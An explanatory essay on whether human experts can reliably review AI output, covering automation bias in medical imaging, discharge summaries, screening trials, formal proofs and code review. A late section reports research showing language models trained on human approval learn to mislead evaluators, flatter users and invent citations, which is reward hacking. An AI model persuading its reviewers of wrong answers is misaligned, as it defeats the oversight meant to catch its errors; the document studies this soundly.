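Experience gives clearer protection against false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst), once with AI marks and once without. On scans where the software had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings when working alone but in only 7 of 30 when they could see the mark. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the mark. Similarly, when the system in Dratsch's study graded a mammogram as more suspicious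 than it was, inexperienced radiologists moved towards its grade more than three times as far as very experienced ones.

An experienced reader can examine a spot the software has marked, and she has seen hundreds of harmless things that look like it. If the software misses a tumour, she has to decide to keep searching an image it has in effect passed as clean. Chen's readers often didn't, or didn't trust what they found. Misses are the more dangerous kind of error in screening, because a false alarm usually leads to another test, while a missed tumour gets no follow-up until the next round.

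### Discharge summaries at NYU Langone

In all of these experiments, people make a choice about a case, but much of the AI output that doctors now approve is text. NYU Langone Health, a hospital group in New York, piloted a tool that drafts the "hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that recounts what happened during the patient's stay. The pilot covered 100 general medicine admissions, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*.

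Residents, the doctors in training who normally write these summaries, changed a smaller share of the AI drafts than of the physician-written drafts. Senior doctors who reviewed the notes found more inaccuracies in those that began as AI drafts. They also rated those notes as more complete and about equally concise and coherent.

The residents may have edited the AI drafts more lightly because a more complete draft needs fewer additions. But if they had been checking each fact against the record, they should have made more corrections to the AI drafts than to the physicians' drafts. William Small, who led the study, thinks the polished text is part of the problem because it can lead clinicians to believe the content is correct. A wrong BI-RADS grade at least looks like a claim that someone could dispute, whereas an invented detail in a fluent paragraph doesn't stand out, and finding it means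 going back to the notes the tool was supposed to save the doctor from reading. The hospital has since linked every statement in the drafts to its source.

The senior doctors caught errors that the residents had left, which is a point in favour of review by someone other than the person using the tool to get through the work. But this was an evaluation, and the doctors' task was to look for inaccuracies. They might have found fewer if they had been signing the same summaries at the end of a shift.

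### Officials outside medicine

Fewer experiments have studied the officials who decide about benefits, children or bail, and the best evidence on them comes from practice. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), the study behind Green's example from Allegheny County, is one of the more encouraging results on human review, because child-welfare staff overrode many of their tool's erroneous scores while doing their own jobs, with information besides the score.

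The same paper reviews earlier research on automation bias and algorithm aversion. It identifies the type of task and the degree of automation as indicators of which tendency will prevail. Complex tasks and time pressure make people more likely to follow the system. Having to answer to others for the decision makes them less likely to, so elected judges and other visible officials may be more careful than an anonymous clerk. This finding suggests that accountability, usually treated as a way of dealing with errors after they happen, can also reduce them.

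An average detection rate could also hide who is harmed by the errors that reviewers miss. In a 2023 paper on algorithmic advice in the public sector, public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc examine both automation bias and what they call "selective adherence", in which officials accept advice that fits their existing beliefs about the kind of person they are assessing and question advice that doesn't. If a caseworker corrected eight in ten wrong fraud flags against Dutch citizens but two in ten against foreigners, and both groups received equal numbers of wrong flags, her detection rate would be 50%, which is inaccurate for both groups. The Dutch tax authority's model counted citizenship as a risk factor, so its errors could easily have matched the prejudices of the authority's officials.

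Agencies can test whether stereotypes affect which errors reviewers catch by planting the same error in files that differ only in the applicant's name or nationality. The medical experiments haven't needed this test because a lung X-ray seldom prompts a stereotype, though a summary of a patient's history might.

### Errors that turn up once in a thousand cases

The experiments contain far more wrong advice than a working system should produce. The share of wrong advice was 14% in the eardrum study, 21% for the dermatologists, 25% for Gaube's physicians and 30% for Dratsch's radiologists. It reached 47% in Chen's study and about half in Qazi's and Choudhury's. Researchers do this because, if one output in a thousand were wrong, each participant would have to review thousands of cases to see a handful of errors.

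Jeremy Wolfe and other psychologists who study visual search have found that people looking for a target in a series of images miss it more often when it is rare. This is partly because they learn that there is almost never anything to find, so they stop looking sooner. They also start to require stronger evidence before reporting a target. These habits are sensible in most jobs, but they mean that a reviewer who readily catches an error that appears in every third case may miss the same error when it appears once a month.

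Cancer is rare in screening. In a large Swedish trial that Sánchez describes, radiologists working without AI found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women. If software missed one cancer in five, a radiologist who checked its work on 5,000 mammograms in a year would encounter perhaps five cancers that it had left unmarked. Chen's readers encountered 14 in a set of 60. If people miss AI errors more often when they are rare, as they do with other targets, the 39% detection rate in Chen's study is more likely to be too high for ordinary practice than too low.

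Other features of the experiments have the opposite effect. The participants had no patient to worry about and, in most of the studies, no earlier images or notes to consult. Many answered on a website. Dratsch's radiologists saw ten correct suggestions in a row before the first wrong one, which may have led them to trust the tool more than radiologists usually trust a new one in a hospital. When researchers choose which outputs to falsify, the errors may also differ from those the software would make by itself. Küper and colleagues chose the outputs to falsify at random, regardless of difficulty, whereas real systems probably fail more on ambiguous cases. The participants in Choudhury's pilot learned of each error immediately, but a radiologist who misses a tumour may hear about it two years later or never.

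It isn't clear which of these influences is strongest, so laboratory detection rates could be higher or lower than those in practice. The Swedish trial offers some reassurance about the total effect. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, which include those that readers had missed, came to 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. If radiologists had overlooked many cancers because the software hadn't flagged them, the rate with AI should have been higher. The trial doesn't show how many of the software's misses the radiologists caught. They may have caught few, and the software may have compensated by finding cancers that two radiologists would have overlooked.

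The benefit of review also depends on how often the system is wrong. If it is wrong in 300 of 1,000 cases and reviewers correct 45% of the errors, they prevent 135 mistakes and leave 165. If it is wrong in 1 case of 1,000 and they correct 20%, they prevent one mistake in every 5,000 cases they read. Advocates of withdrawing review can argue that this is very little for so much work. Defenders can answer that nobody can know the error rate is that low without independently checking a large number of cases. If the error rate rises after a software update, reviewers who are used to a nearly perfect system are poorly placed to notice.

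### How far the findings hold for experts

Three of these studies recorded clinicians' conclusions first without help and then after wrong advice, and in all three the advice made them worse. Performance fell by 32 points among Chen's mammogram readers, 20 points among the most experienced of Hedman's doctors and 7 points among Küper's dermatologists. This is good evidence that qualification alone doesn't protect reviewers from wrong advice. The main exception is that very experienced readers seem able to dismiss false alarms.

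The size of the effect is much less certain. One estimate is a fall of 7 points and another is a fall of 32, which would justify quite different policies. The 32-point fall comes from a study of ten readers, and the 7-point fall comes from people who had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, which few hospitals require. Sánchez, who appraised much of this literature, concludes that single or design-limited studies can't establish how large or lasting the harm from relying on AI is. These studies also don't show that AI advice is more misleading than a colleague's.

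Most of the evidence also comes from a few kinds of medical image. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, notes that no comparable experiment has exposed sonographers to deliberately wrong suggestions during live ultrasound scanning, a task similar to those researchers have tested. Lawyers checking a machine-drafted filing and caseworkers reading a recommended refusal do less similar work, because they deal with text and rules. The nearest evidence for their work is the NYU Langone pilot, which measured editing and inaccuracies in 100 summaries but did not include deliberately planted errors.

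## Whether an expert with AI beats the AI alone

Whether a hospital should keep its reviewers depends on how often they override the software when it is right, as well as how often they catch its errors. The hospital has to compare the decisions they sign with those the software would have made alone.

### The break-even error rate

Let e be the share of AI outputs that are wrong, d the reviewer's detection rate and f her false override rate. Some errors remain after review because she misses them, and these make up e(1 − d) of all outputs. Others are new, because she has replaced a correct output with a wrong decision, and these make up (1 − e)f. The final error rate is therefore:

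e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

If the AI's error rate is e, and the expert corrects a fraction d of its errors but introduces errors into a fraction f of its correct answers, her review lowers the error rate only if she corrects more errors than she introduces, which means e × d must be greater than (1 − e) × f.

Suppose she corrects 40% of wrong outputs and spoils 2% of correct ones. The table shows what happens to 1,000 outputs.

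| AI error rate | Errors by the AI | Errors she corrects | Errors she introduces | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 18 | 78 |
| 4.8% | 48 | 19 | 19 | 48 |
| 1% | 10 | 4 | 20 | 26 |

The same reviewer cuts a 10% error rate to 7.8% but raises a 1% error rate to about 2.6%. The break-even error rate is e = f/(d + f), or 0.02/0.42, about 4.8%. If the software's error rate is below that, the hospital would have fewer errors if she signed everything unread.

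A false override rate of 2% is low compared with the rates in the experiments. In Dratsch's mammography study, the very experienced radiologists had a detection rate of 45.5% and a false override rate of 17.7%, which puts their break-even point at 28%. The inexperienced radiologists' two rates were about equal, so their break-even point is about 50%. Some of these overrides would have done no harm, since neighbouring categories can lead to the same care. The true break-even points are therefore probably lower, but they are unlikely to be anywhere near 1%.

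### Unequal errors and a falling detection rate

The formula weights all errors equally, but a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary second test. If correcting one of the AI's errors does k times as much good as a new error does harm, the break-even point becomes f/(k × d + f). With k = 10, it drops from 4.8% to about 0.5%. At a 1% error rate, the reviewer in the table would still be worth having, although she would introduce more errors than she corrected.

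That is a good argument for review in cancer screening, but it depends on which errors the reviewer corrects and which she makes. If she clears a mammogram on which the software had correctly marked a tumour, the harm is the same as if the software had missed the cancer itself. A hospital therefore needs separate detection and false override rates for missed problems and for false alarms. If experience mainly helps reviewers dismiss false alarms, as the experiments suggest, many of their corrections will be of less serious errors.

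The formula also treats the reviewer's detection rate, d, as fixed. People tend to overlook rare targets, so this rate will probably fall as the system improves. If it fell to 20% and she still wrongly overrode 2% of correct outputs, the break-even point would rise to about 9%. But she might also override a trusted system less often. If her false override rate also fell, to 0.2%, the break-even point would be about 1%.

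If software is wrong once in 100 cases, a reviewer has to be 99 times as likely to change a wrong output as a right one just to match the software's accuracy. If it is wrong once in 1,000 cases, she has to be 999 times as likely. Few people could do that from the same image the software analyzed. A reviewer has a much better chance if she has information the software lacks, such as the fact that the patient had surgery last year.

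The error rate can change too. If an update raised it from 1% to 10%, the reviewer in the table would go from doing harm to doing good. The formula also leaves out the purposes of review other than accuracy, such as giving the patient someone who can explain the decision.

### One X-ray study, two comparisons

Studies can compare a clinician using AI with the clinician alone or with the AI alone, and the two comparisons often give different results. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) gives enough detail to make both. The 94 participants were 54 radiography students and 40 qualified radiographers, who take X-rays and in some countries also report on them. Each participant received three X-ray examinations drawn at random from a set of 21, all of the arm or hand.

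Participants first judged each image unaided. They then saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI, and finally its yes-or-no answer with its confidence as a percentage. Their accuracy rose from 52.2% unaided to 60.6% after seeing the AI's answer. It rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when the AI was wrong.

Rainey and colleagues suggest that the timing of participants' final judgements may partly explain the improvement. The unaided score counts judgements on single images, while the final score counts judgements on whole examinations, which participants made after seeing every image.

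The participants were right in 149 of their 245 final judgements (60.8%). They would have done slightly better by copying the AI every time, because 153 of those judgements (62.4%) were on examinations that the AI had got right. The participants seem to have beaten the AI if they are compared with its score on the 21 examinations, which was 12 right (57.1%). But that score counts each examination once, and the participants saw some examinations more often than others.

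The formula gives the same result. Participants' final answers were right in 52 of the 92 judgements where the AI was wrong, a detection rate of 57%, and wrong in 56 of the 153 where it was right, a false override rate of 37%. At those rates, review breaks even when the AI is wrong about 39% of the time, and the AI was wrong in just under 38% of the judgements.

The average combines two groups with different results. By the published counts, qualified radiographers were right in 66 of 102 judgements, against 63 for the AI, while students were right in 78 of 143, against 90 for the AI. The radiographers' lead of three correct answers could easily be chance, but it fits the case for giving review to qualified people. Participants also worked under poor conditions, with more than 40% using a mobile phone and only three using a diagnostic workstation.

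The participants and the AI made different mistakes. Without help, participants were right on 62% of the examinations that the AI got wrong, but only 49% of those it got right. If they had always known when to trust the AI, they would have been right about 86% of the time, which is better than either could do alone. But they couldn't tell whose answer to use.

### The average across experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' g is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores.

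In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in expert review. Some of these people were experts, such as doctors, but others were students or online workers.

The main exception was when people outperformed the AI, in which case the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

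One study used the same design for several tasks, and its AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people alone were 55% accurate and people with the AI were 69% accurate, which was worse than the AI alone. On the birds, people alone were 81% accurate and people with the AI were 90% accurate, so they must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 errors the AI made, or 63%.

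The experiments found losses where the AI outperformed people, which is a problem for a hospital that buys software because it outperforms the staff. These losses also fit the formula, because a reviewer has less to correct when the AI is good and is less likely to recognise an error when she is worse at the task than the AI.

The type of task also mattered. Tasks with a fixed set of answers, which supplied about 85% of the results, showed a loss (g = −0.27). Tasks that involved creating something, such as text or an image, showed a gain that was not statistically significant (g = 0.19). Reviewing a drafted letter has something in common with both kinds. The AI's explanations and statements of its confidence made no significant difference to whether the combination beat both the person alone and the AI alone.

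The average loss can be discounted a little because Vaccaro and colleagues compared each combination with the human or the AI alone, whichever did better in that experiment. In a small experiment, chance partly decides which looks better, whereas a hospital has to choose in advance and may choose wrongly. The results also varied so much between experiments that the average predicts little about any particular ward.

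The same researchers repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and read the studies and extract the numbers from 420 papers. People with AI again beat people alone (g = 0.53) and again fell short of whichever did better alone, people or AI (g = −0.35). When the researchers left out eight experiments with unusual results, the shortfall shrank to −0.20 but remained significant. They checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves, so errors by the agents could have affected the figures.

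Of 451 experiments, only 54 measured the AI alone. The others can show that AI helps people, but not whether adding a person improves on the AI alone. This may be why *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, could report benefits for human-AI teams in most of them without settling whether the human was needed.

Medical studies that do make the comparison have similar results. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes an analysis of 52 clinical studies by Liu and others, who found that AI generally helped clinicians, but that the two together outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Clinicians gained more from seeing the case and the AI's output together than from judging first and seeing the output afterwards. The dermatologists who committed to an answer first resisted wrong advice, but they resisted correct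 advice just as firmly, which causes more errors than it prevents if the AI is usually right.

### Why radiologists waste good predictions

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had professional radiologists read cases with and without AI predictions, and with and without contextual information about the patient. The contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but the AI predictions made no difference on average.

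Agarwal and colleagues blame two mistakes by the radiologists, who gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading. Suppose a radiologist starts from even odds of pneumonia and raises them to 3 to 1 after reading the X-ray, and the AI also gives 3 to 1. If the two estimates came from separate evidence, she should multiply the odds and conclude 9 to 1, or 90%. But if both are based on the same shadow on the X-ray, the AI's estimate adds almost no information, and she should stay near 75%.

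The same group of reviewers can show automation bias and also underweight the AI. Rainey's participants failed to correct 43% of the AI's wrong answers and rejected 37% of its right ones. Telling them to trust the AI more would have led them to reject fewer right answers but leave more wrong ones uncorrected, and telling them to trust it less would have done the reverse.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can overcome these mistakes, it is best to give each case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person assisted by AI. This challenges both defenders and sceptics of review, since radiologists would keep some cases but lose the software's opinion on them. In their revised version of August 2026, they still warn that full automation may not be best where people have information that the AI lacks. The result about context supports that warning, and is a reason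 to prefer a reviewer who has met the patient to one who works from the image.

### Physicians with language models

Sánchez's review describes a randomised trial in which physicians worked through written diagnostic cases with or without GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. Those with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

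Together, the three scores suggest that the model could provide a good deal of correct information that didn't reach the physicians' answers, though the first two alone would suggest that it was useless. This doesn't mean a hospital should use the model alone, because the trial's written cases already contained the facts somebody had chosen to record. The physicians couldn't examine the patients, which removed their main advantage. GPT-4 is also an old model by now, and the gap between AI and physicians may have grown since.

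Later evidence is thin. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched for studies up to June 2025 and found ten qualifying peer-reviewed studies. In the two that measured composite scores for diagnosis and management, clinicians with a language model scored about 5 points higher than clinicians alone, but the expected range in a new setting ran from 32 points worse to 41 points better. In studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians with the model did not consistently beat it. Documentation quality improved, but factual error rates remained at about 26 to 36%.

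In a 2026 preprint, *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues asked 21 clinicians to each judge four real children's records for autism, two with the team's software and two without. The software, built on an older language model called BioBERT, underlines sentences that match the diagnostic criteria and suggests a diagnosis. Clinicians were right in 57% of cases with it and 67% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

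Leroy and colleagues deliberately included cases that the software got wrong. By the published percentages, its suggestion was right in 32 of the 42 decisions (76%) where clinicians could see it. Clinicians did worse with the software than without it, and also worse than the software alone. Those who had finished their medical training rejected 67% of its wrong suggestions, but also 44% of its right ones. Trainees rejected none of the wrong ones and 31% of the right ones.

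The software was wrong in only ten of those decisions, so these rates are imprecise. The comparison may also favour the software, because the correct diagnoses were set by the same group of labellers whose work had trained it, although these records were not in the training data. A clinician who disagreed with the labellers for a good reason would have been marked wrong.

The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study in which groups of several people and several AI models made more accurate diagnoses than people or models alone. According to ScienceBlog's *Human-AI Teams Make Better Medical Diagnoses*, the study covered over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 cases and used five language models. The researchers say the mixed groups did better because people and models make different kinds of error, so one can make up for the other.

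Rainey's data contained the same kind of difference, but her participants couldn't use it, probably because expert review is a poor way to pool opinions. One person sees one machine's answer and decides how much weight to give it, which Agarwal's radiologists got wrong. A group can instead give every opinion a fixed weight. The study used written cases too, so it doesn't show that hospitals could get the same gain with patients.

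### Fewer readings in Swedish breast screening

The Swedish breast-screening trial MASAI tested reduced human review. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Two radiologists, the standard number, read each mammogram that scored 10, and one read each of the others.

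The main outcome was interval cancers, which surface between screening rounds. The two groups were almost the same size, with 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the standard group. The researchers had decided in advance to call AI-supported screening no worse if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher than with standard screening. They narrowly did, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher.

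ecancer's news report *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) states that AI support reduced later diagnoses by 12%. The trial did observe that difference, but it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The trial is good evidence that removing many second readings didn't cause a large rise in missed cancers, but weak evidence that AI support prevented any missed cancers.

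The gain at screening itself was clearer. Radiologists in the AI group found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the standard group. Sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. Reading workload fell by 44% in the AI group, according to Sánchez.

However, screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, and that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Standard screening would probably have found some of the other 65 a round later, and finding them sooner is a benefit if earlier treatment helps. Others may have been overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused harm. Both kinds raise measured sensitivity. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, but the next screening round should help distinguish the two kinds, because earlier detection ought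 to leave fewer cancers to find in that round.

MASAI compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it, and no women were screened by AI alone. Gommers told ecancer that the study does not support replacing professionals with AI, since at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. The radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and all the sites used the same type of mammography machine and the same AI system.

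The software's scores suggest why that one reader may still matter. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested the version used in MASAI on past mammograms. That version gave its top score to 87% of the cancers found at screening, so about one in eight would have gone to a single radiologist in the trial. It also gave its top score to 45% of interval cancers, which radiologists had not caught at screening. The software and the radiologists could therefore each catch cancers the other might miss, and the trial used the software's scores to assign a second radiologist to the mammograms that most needed one.

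The formula shows the advantage of directing review in this way. Suppose software is wrong in 1% of cases overall but can identify the riskiest tenth, where it is wrong in 8%. The reviewer in the table would raise the overall error rate to about 2.6% if she reviewed every case, but lower it to about 0.9% if she reviewed only the riskiest tenth. This works only if the software's confidence estimates are reliable, and, as Gitau warned, neural networks tend to be overconfident.

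Another screening trial, ScreenTrustCAD, did test the AI by itself. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and the AI alone found 2% fewer. Both met the trial's standard for being no worse than two radiologists. The radiologist with AI found about 6% more cancers than the AI alone, although the uncertainty ranges for the two results overlap. A second reader who can recall additional women will nearly always find a few more cancers, so the value of keeping her also depends on how many healthy women she calls back.

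## Whether experts can judge work beyond their own skill or reading speed

The radiologists in the Swedish trial could have read every mammogram without the software. Reviewers lose that independent basis for judgement when a system's work is beyond their skill or when it produces more than they have time to read.

Several things make review harder as systems improve. The remaining errors are subtler, and they are rarer, which makes people more likely to miss them. A language model that used to invent drugs may now recommend a real one at the right dose, for a patient whose notes mention an allergy to it on page 40. The output is often longer, because a system that once gave a grade can now write the whole report. The reviewer may also be unable to do the work herself, either because it was always beyond her or because she has lost practice. The law can give her the power to intervene, but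 it can't ensure that she still knows when to use it, as the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) points out.

As errors become rarer, the reviewer's employer also faces worse incentives. If a hospital can reward her only when she catches an error, it has to pay more per catch or her attention will drift. Knowledge at Wharton's *When better AI makes oversight harder* lists ways an organisation might respond, including choosing a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

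### When checking is easier than doing

Some AI output is easier to check than to produce, just as factoring 8,051 by hand takes a while but anyone can quickly confirm that 83 × 97 works. When software marks a tumour on a mammogram, the radiologist can check it by looking at the marked spot, but when it marks nothing, she has to read the whole mammogram to check the result, as she would have without the software.

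A lawyer can confirm in a minute that a cited case exists, even in a field she doesn't know, but to find out whether the filing leaves out a contrary ruling, she has to do the research herself. In *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on overloaded reviewers, Naito (2026) notes that a summary made up entirely of statements from its source can still reverse the source's meaning by leaving something out.

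People often skip even easy checks. Naito cites a 2025 case from Georgia in which a filing relied on court decisions that did not exist. Neither the lawyer who filed it nor the trial judge noticed, and the judge relied on them in an order that an appeal court later threw out. He also cites a finding that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at two leading computer science conferences contained at least two probably invented references, which peer reviewers could have found with a search engine.

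### What a Lean check guarantees

Mathematicians have the best tool for checking work beyond the reader's own ability. Lean is a program in which a person or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small core of the program checks that every step follows from the axioms and the rules of logic. Nobody has to understand the proof to know that it is valid, however long it is.

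In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of its Astra model, in fields ranging from coding theory to lattice cryptography. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote a Lean version of each argument. In October, the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, The Next Web reported. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors.

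Manuscripts without Lean proofs need human readers. In February, OpenAI published its attempts at ten research-level problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which describes the correctness of such proofs as "hard to establish without expert review". If a third of the 722 manuscripts had no Lean proof and each took a specialist a week to check, the work would take one person about five years, and few people would be qualified to do it.

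People still have to decide whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Lean's conventions can cause mistakes. For example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and division by zero also gives 0. Someone who copies a formula from a paper without allowing for these conventions may prove a different theorem. A definition can also be so strict that nothing satisfies it, which makes every claim about the things it describes trivially true. The reader should also check whether the proof relies on any extra axioms, which Lean can list.

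Checking the statement and its definitions is much less work than checking the proof. They may take up a page or two, while the August paper ran to nearly 250 pages. The reader has to understand the question well but doesn't need to be able to answer it, so this is the clearest case in which an expert can judge work she couldn't have produced.

Lean can't check whether a result is new or important. Experts who read the August paper told Scientific American that two of its most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. OpenAI had originally claimed that there had been no progress on the problems for at least a decade. Spotting the missing citations required knowing the literature, and the experts needed days to go through the paper.

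Few professional decisions can be checked the way Lean checks a proof. A program can confirm that a dose is within the permitted range or that a benefit calculation adds up, but nobody has a formal definition of "medically necessary" to check a refusal against. One response is to choose tasks that are easy to check. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that its collection of unsolved mathematics problems includes only those whose solutions a computer can verify, so that nobody has to read each AI-generated proof. A hospital could choose AI tasks the same way, but that would exclude most of medicine.

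### Errors in an expert-made test

A computer check can also fail because the people who set it up made a mistake. FrontierMath is Epoch's test of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, which expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. An AI model submits its answer as a short program, and Epoch's software marks it.

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in its FrontierMath benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, staff believed most of the flags were valid and planned to follow up with a thorough human review. On 12 June, Epoch released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 of the original 350 and removing 12, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

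The errors probably went unnoticed for so long because AI models failed most of the problems, so a question with a wrong answer in the key looked like a hard one. Once models became good at the test, their disagreement with the key was a reason to check it again.

The typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days, so a 42% error rate is weak evidence about routine work such as reading X-rays. It is good evidence that experts make many mistakes near the limit of their ability, even when others vet their work. A reviewer who overrules an AI system on a question that hard may therefore be the one who is wrong. Epoch also reversed the usual arrangement by having AI look for mistakes in work that experts had approved and having people decide whether the mistakes were real.

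### Twice as much code

Programming gives the clearest evidence on volume, because companies keep records of who reviewed what. Another engineer normally reads and approves a change before it is merged into a company's shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a target of doubling the number of merged changes per engineer within a year. By the end of the study, AI was writing about 90% of the changes.

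| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Changes written per active developer each month** | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| **Changes reviewed by at least one person** | 89% | 68% |
| **Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment** | 39% | 21% |
| **Changes reviewed by an automated tool** | 19% | 84% |
| **Changes merged** | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. The company also had more developers, so the total number of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers rose only to 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many changes to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. By these figures, the number of changes that no person commented on about quadrupled.

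Meanwhile, the share of changes merged fell only slightly, and the share that developers later had to undo did not rise. He and colleagues find no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but they don't think these rates settle whether review was still working. The merge rate measures how often changes get through, so it is a poor guide to quality if reviewers have become more lenient. Developers undo a change only if somebody notices a fault and decides to reverse the change rather than repair it. Neither rate detects undiscovered security holes or code that will be hard to maintain.

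One possible warning sign is that by April 2026, AI use was associated with a 2.6-fold rise in bug fixes per developer, compared with a 1.8-fold rise in changes of all kinds. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. But they found that in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project than a new feature, which is mildly reassuring.

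The flat rates therefore have several possible explanations. The AI's code may have been good enough that less review did no harm, or the automated tools may have caught what people used to catch. Human review may never have caught much. Or undetected faults may be building up. To tell these apart, the company would have to examine a random sample of the changes that people approved without comment. A hospital that tracked only signed reports and complaints would face the same uncertainty.

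Other studies suggest that reviewers are doing less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, in code from 224 organisations, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen by June 2026 to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes made with AI, and to 46% for other changes. Since comments fell for both kinds, reviewers may be short of time in general rather than especially trusting of AI. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that people in open-source projects closed most changes made jointly by humans and AI without any explicit review.

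The evidence is mixed, but when people do read AI-written code, they don't seem to read it more carelessly than other code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) examines changes written by five AI coding agents. People merged these changes faster on average than human-written ones, but changes from four of the five agents attracted more comments. He et al. similarly found that, after allowing for size, AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments than others and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. The larger problem is that people never really examine much of the code AI writes.

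### Answers trained to win approval

An AI system may also become better at persuading its reviewers. Developers often train language models by rewarding the answers that people prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If those people can't always tell which answers are right, they may reward wrong answers that seem right.

Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using question answering and programming tasks. Models trained on an imperfect stand-in for human judgement learned to persuade evaluators even when their answers were wrong. The team also trained models only on whether their answers were correct. These models gave more correct answers, and evaluators accepted far fewer additional wrong answers than after the first kind of training.

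The check also showed that human approval rose only slightly or even fell as the second group of models became more accurate. On the question-answering task, nothing had rewarded those models for explaining themselves well, so evaluators often found their explanations unconvincing and marked themselves unsure. An agency that relied on its reviewers' agreement rate could therefore pick the more persuasive system over the more accurate one.

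The models in that experiment are now old, but researchers are still working on the problem. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes when people's preferences push a model towards agreeing with its users. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) applies the idea to invented references. The only way to tell whether an answer is well sourced or just looks it is to check, which takes a lot of work, and the people who rate answers for training usually don't. Wen and colleagues also found that a detector trained to recognise deliberately misleading answers did not work on models that had learned to mislead without anyone intending it.

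Most hospitals don't train the models they buy, so their reviewers don't directly cause this problem. The risk is greater when a developer uses the reviewers' approvals to improve the product, because reviewers could then agree with the model more often without the decisions getting better.

### Reviewers who had already done the work

Experts are harder to persuade when they know the problem well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave each of the central questions from two unpublished AI research papers to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to each write a paper. Researchers from the original teams then graded these papers as if they had been submitted to a leading conference.

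The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. One agent had tried a few ways to detect a particular change in a model's data, failed, and concluded that no method of that kind would work. Viet Nguyen, who had spent months on the same problem, called this "a huge leap". Someone new to the problem might have accepted the conclusion, since the agent had run real experiments and reported them honestly.

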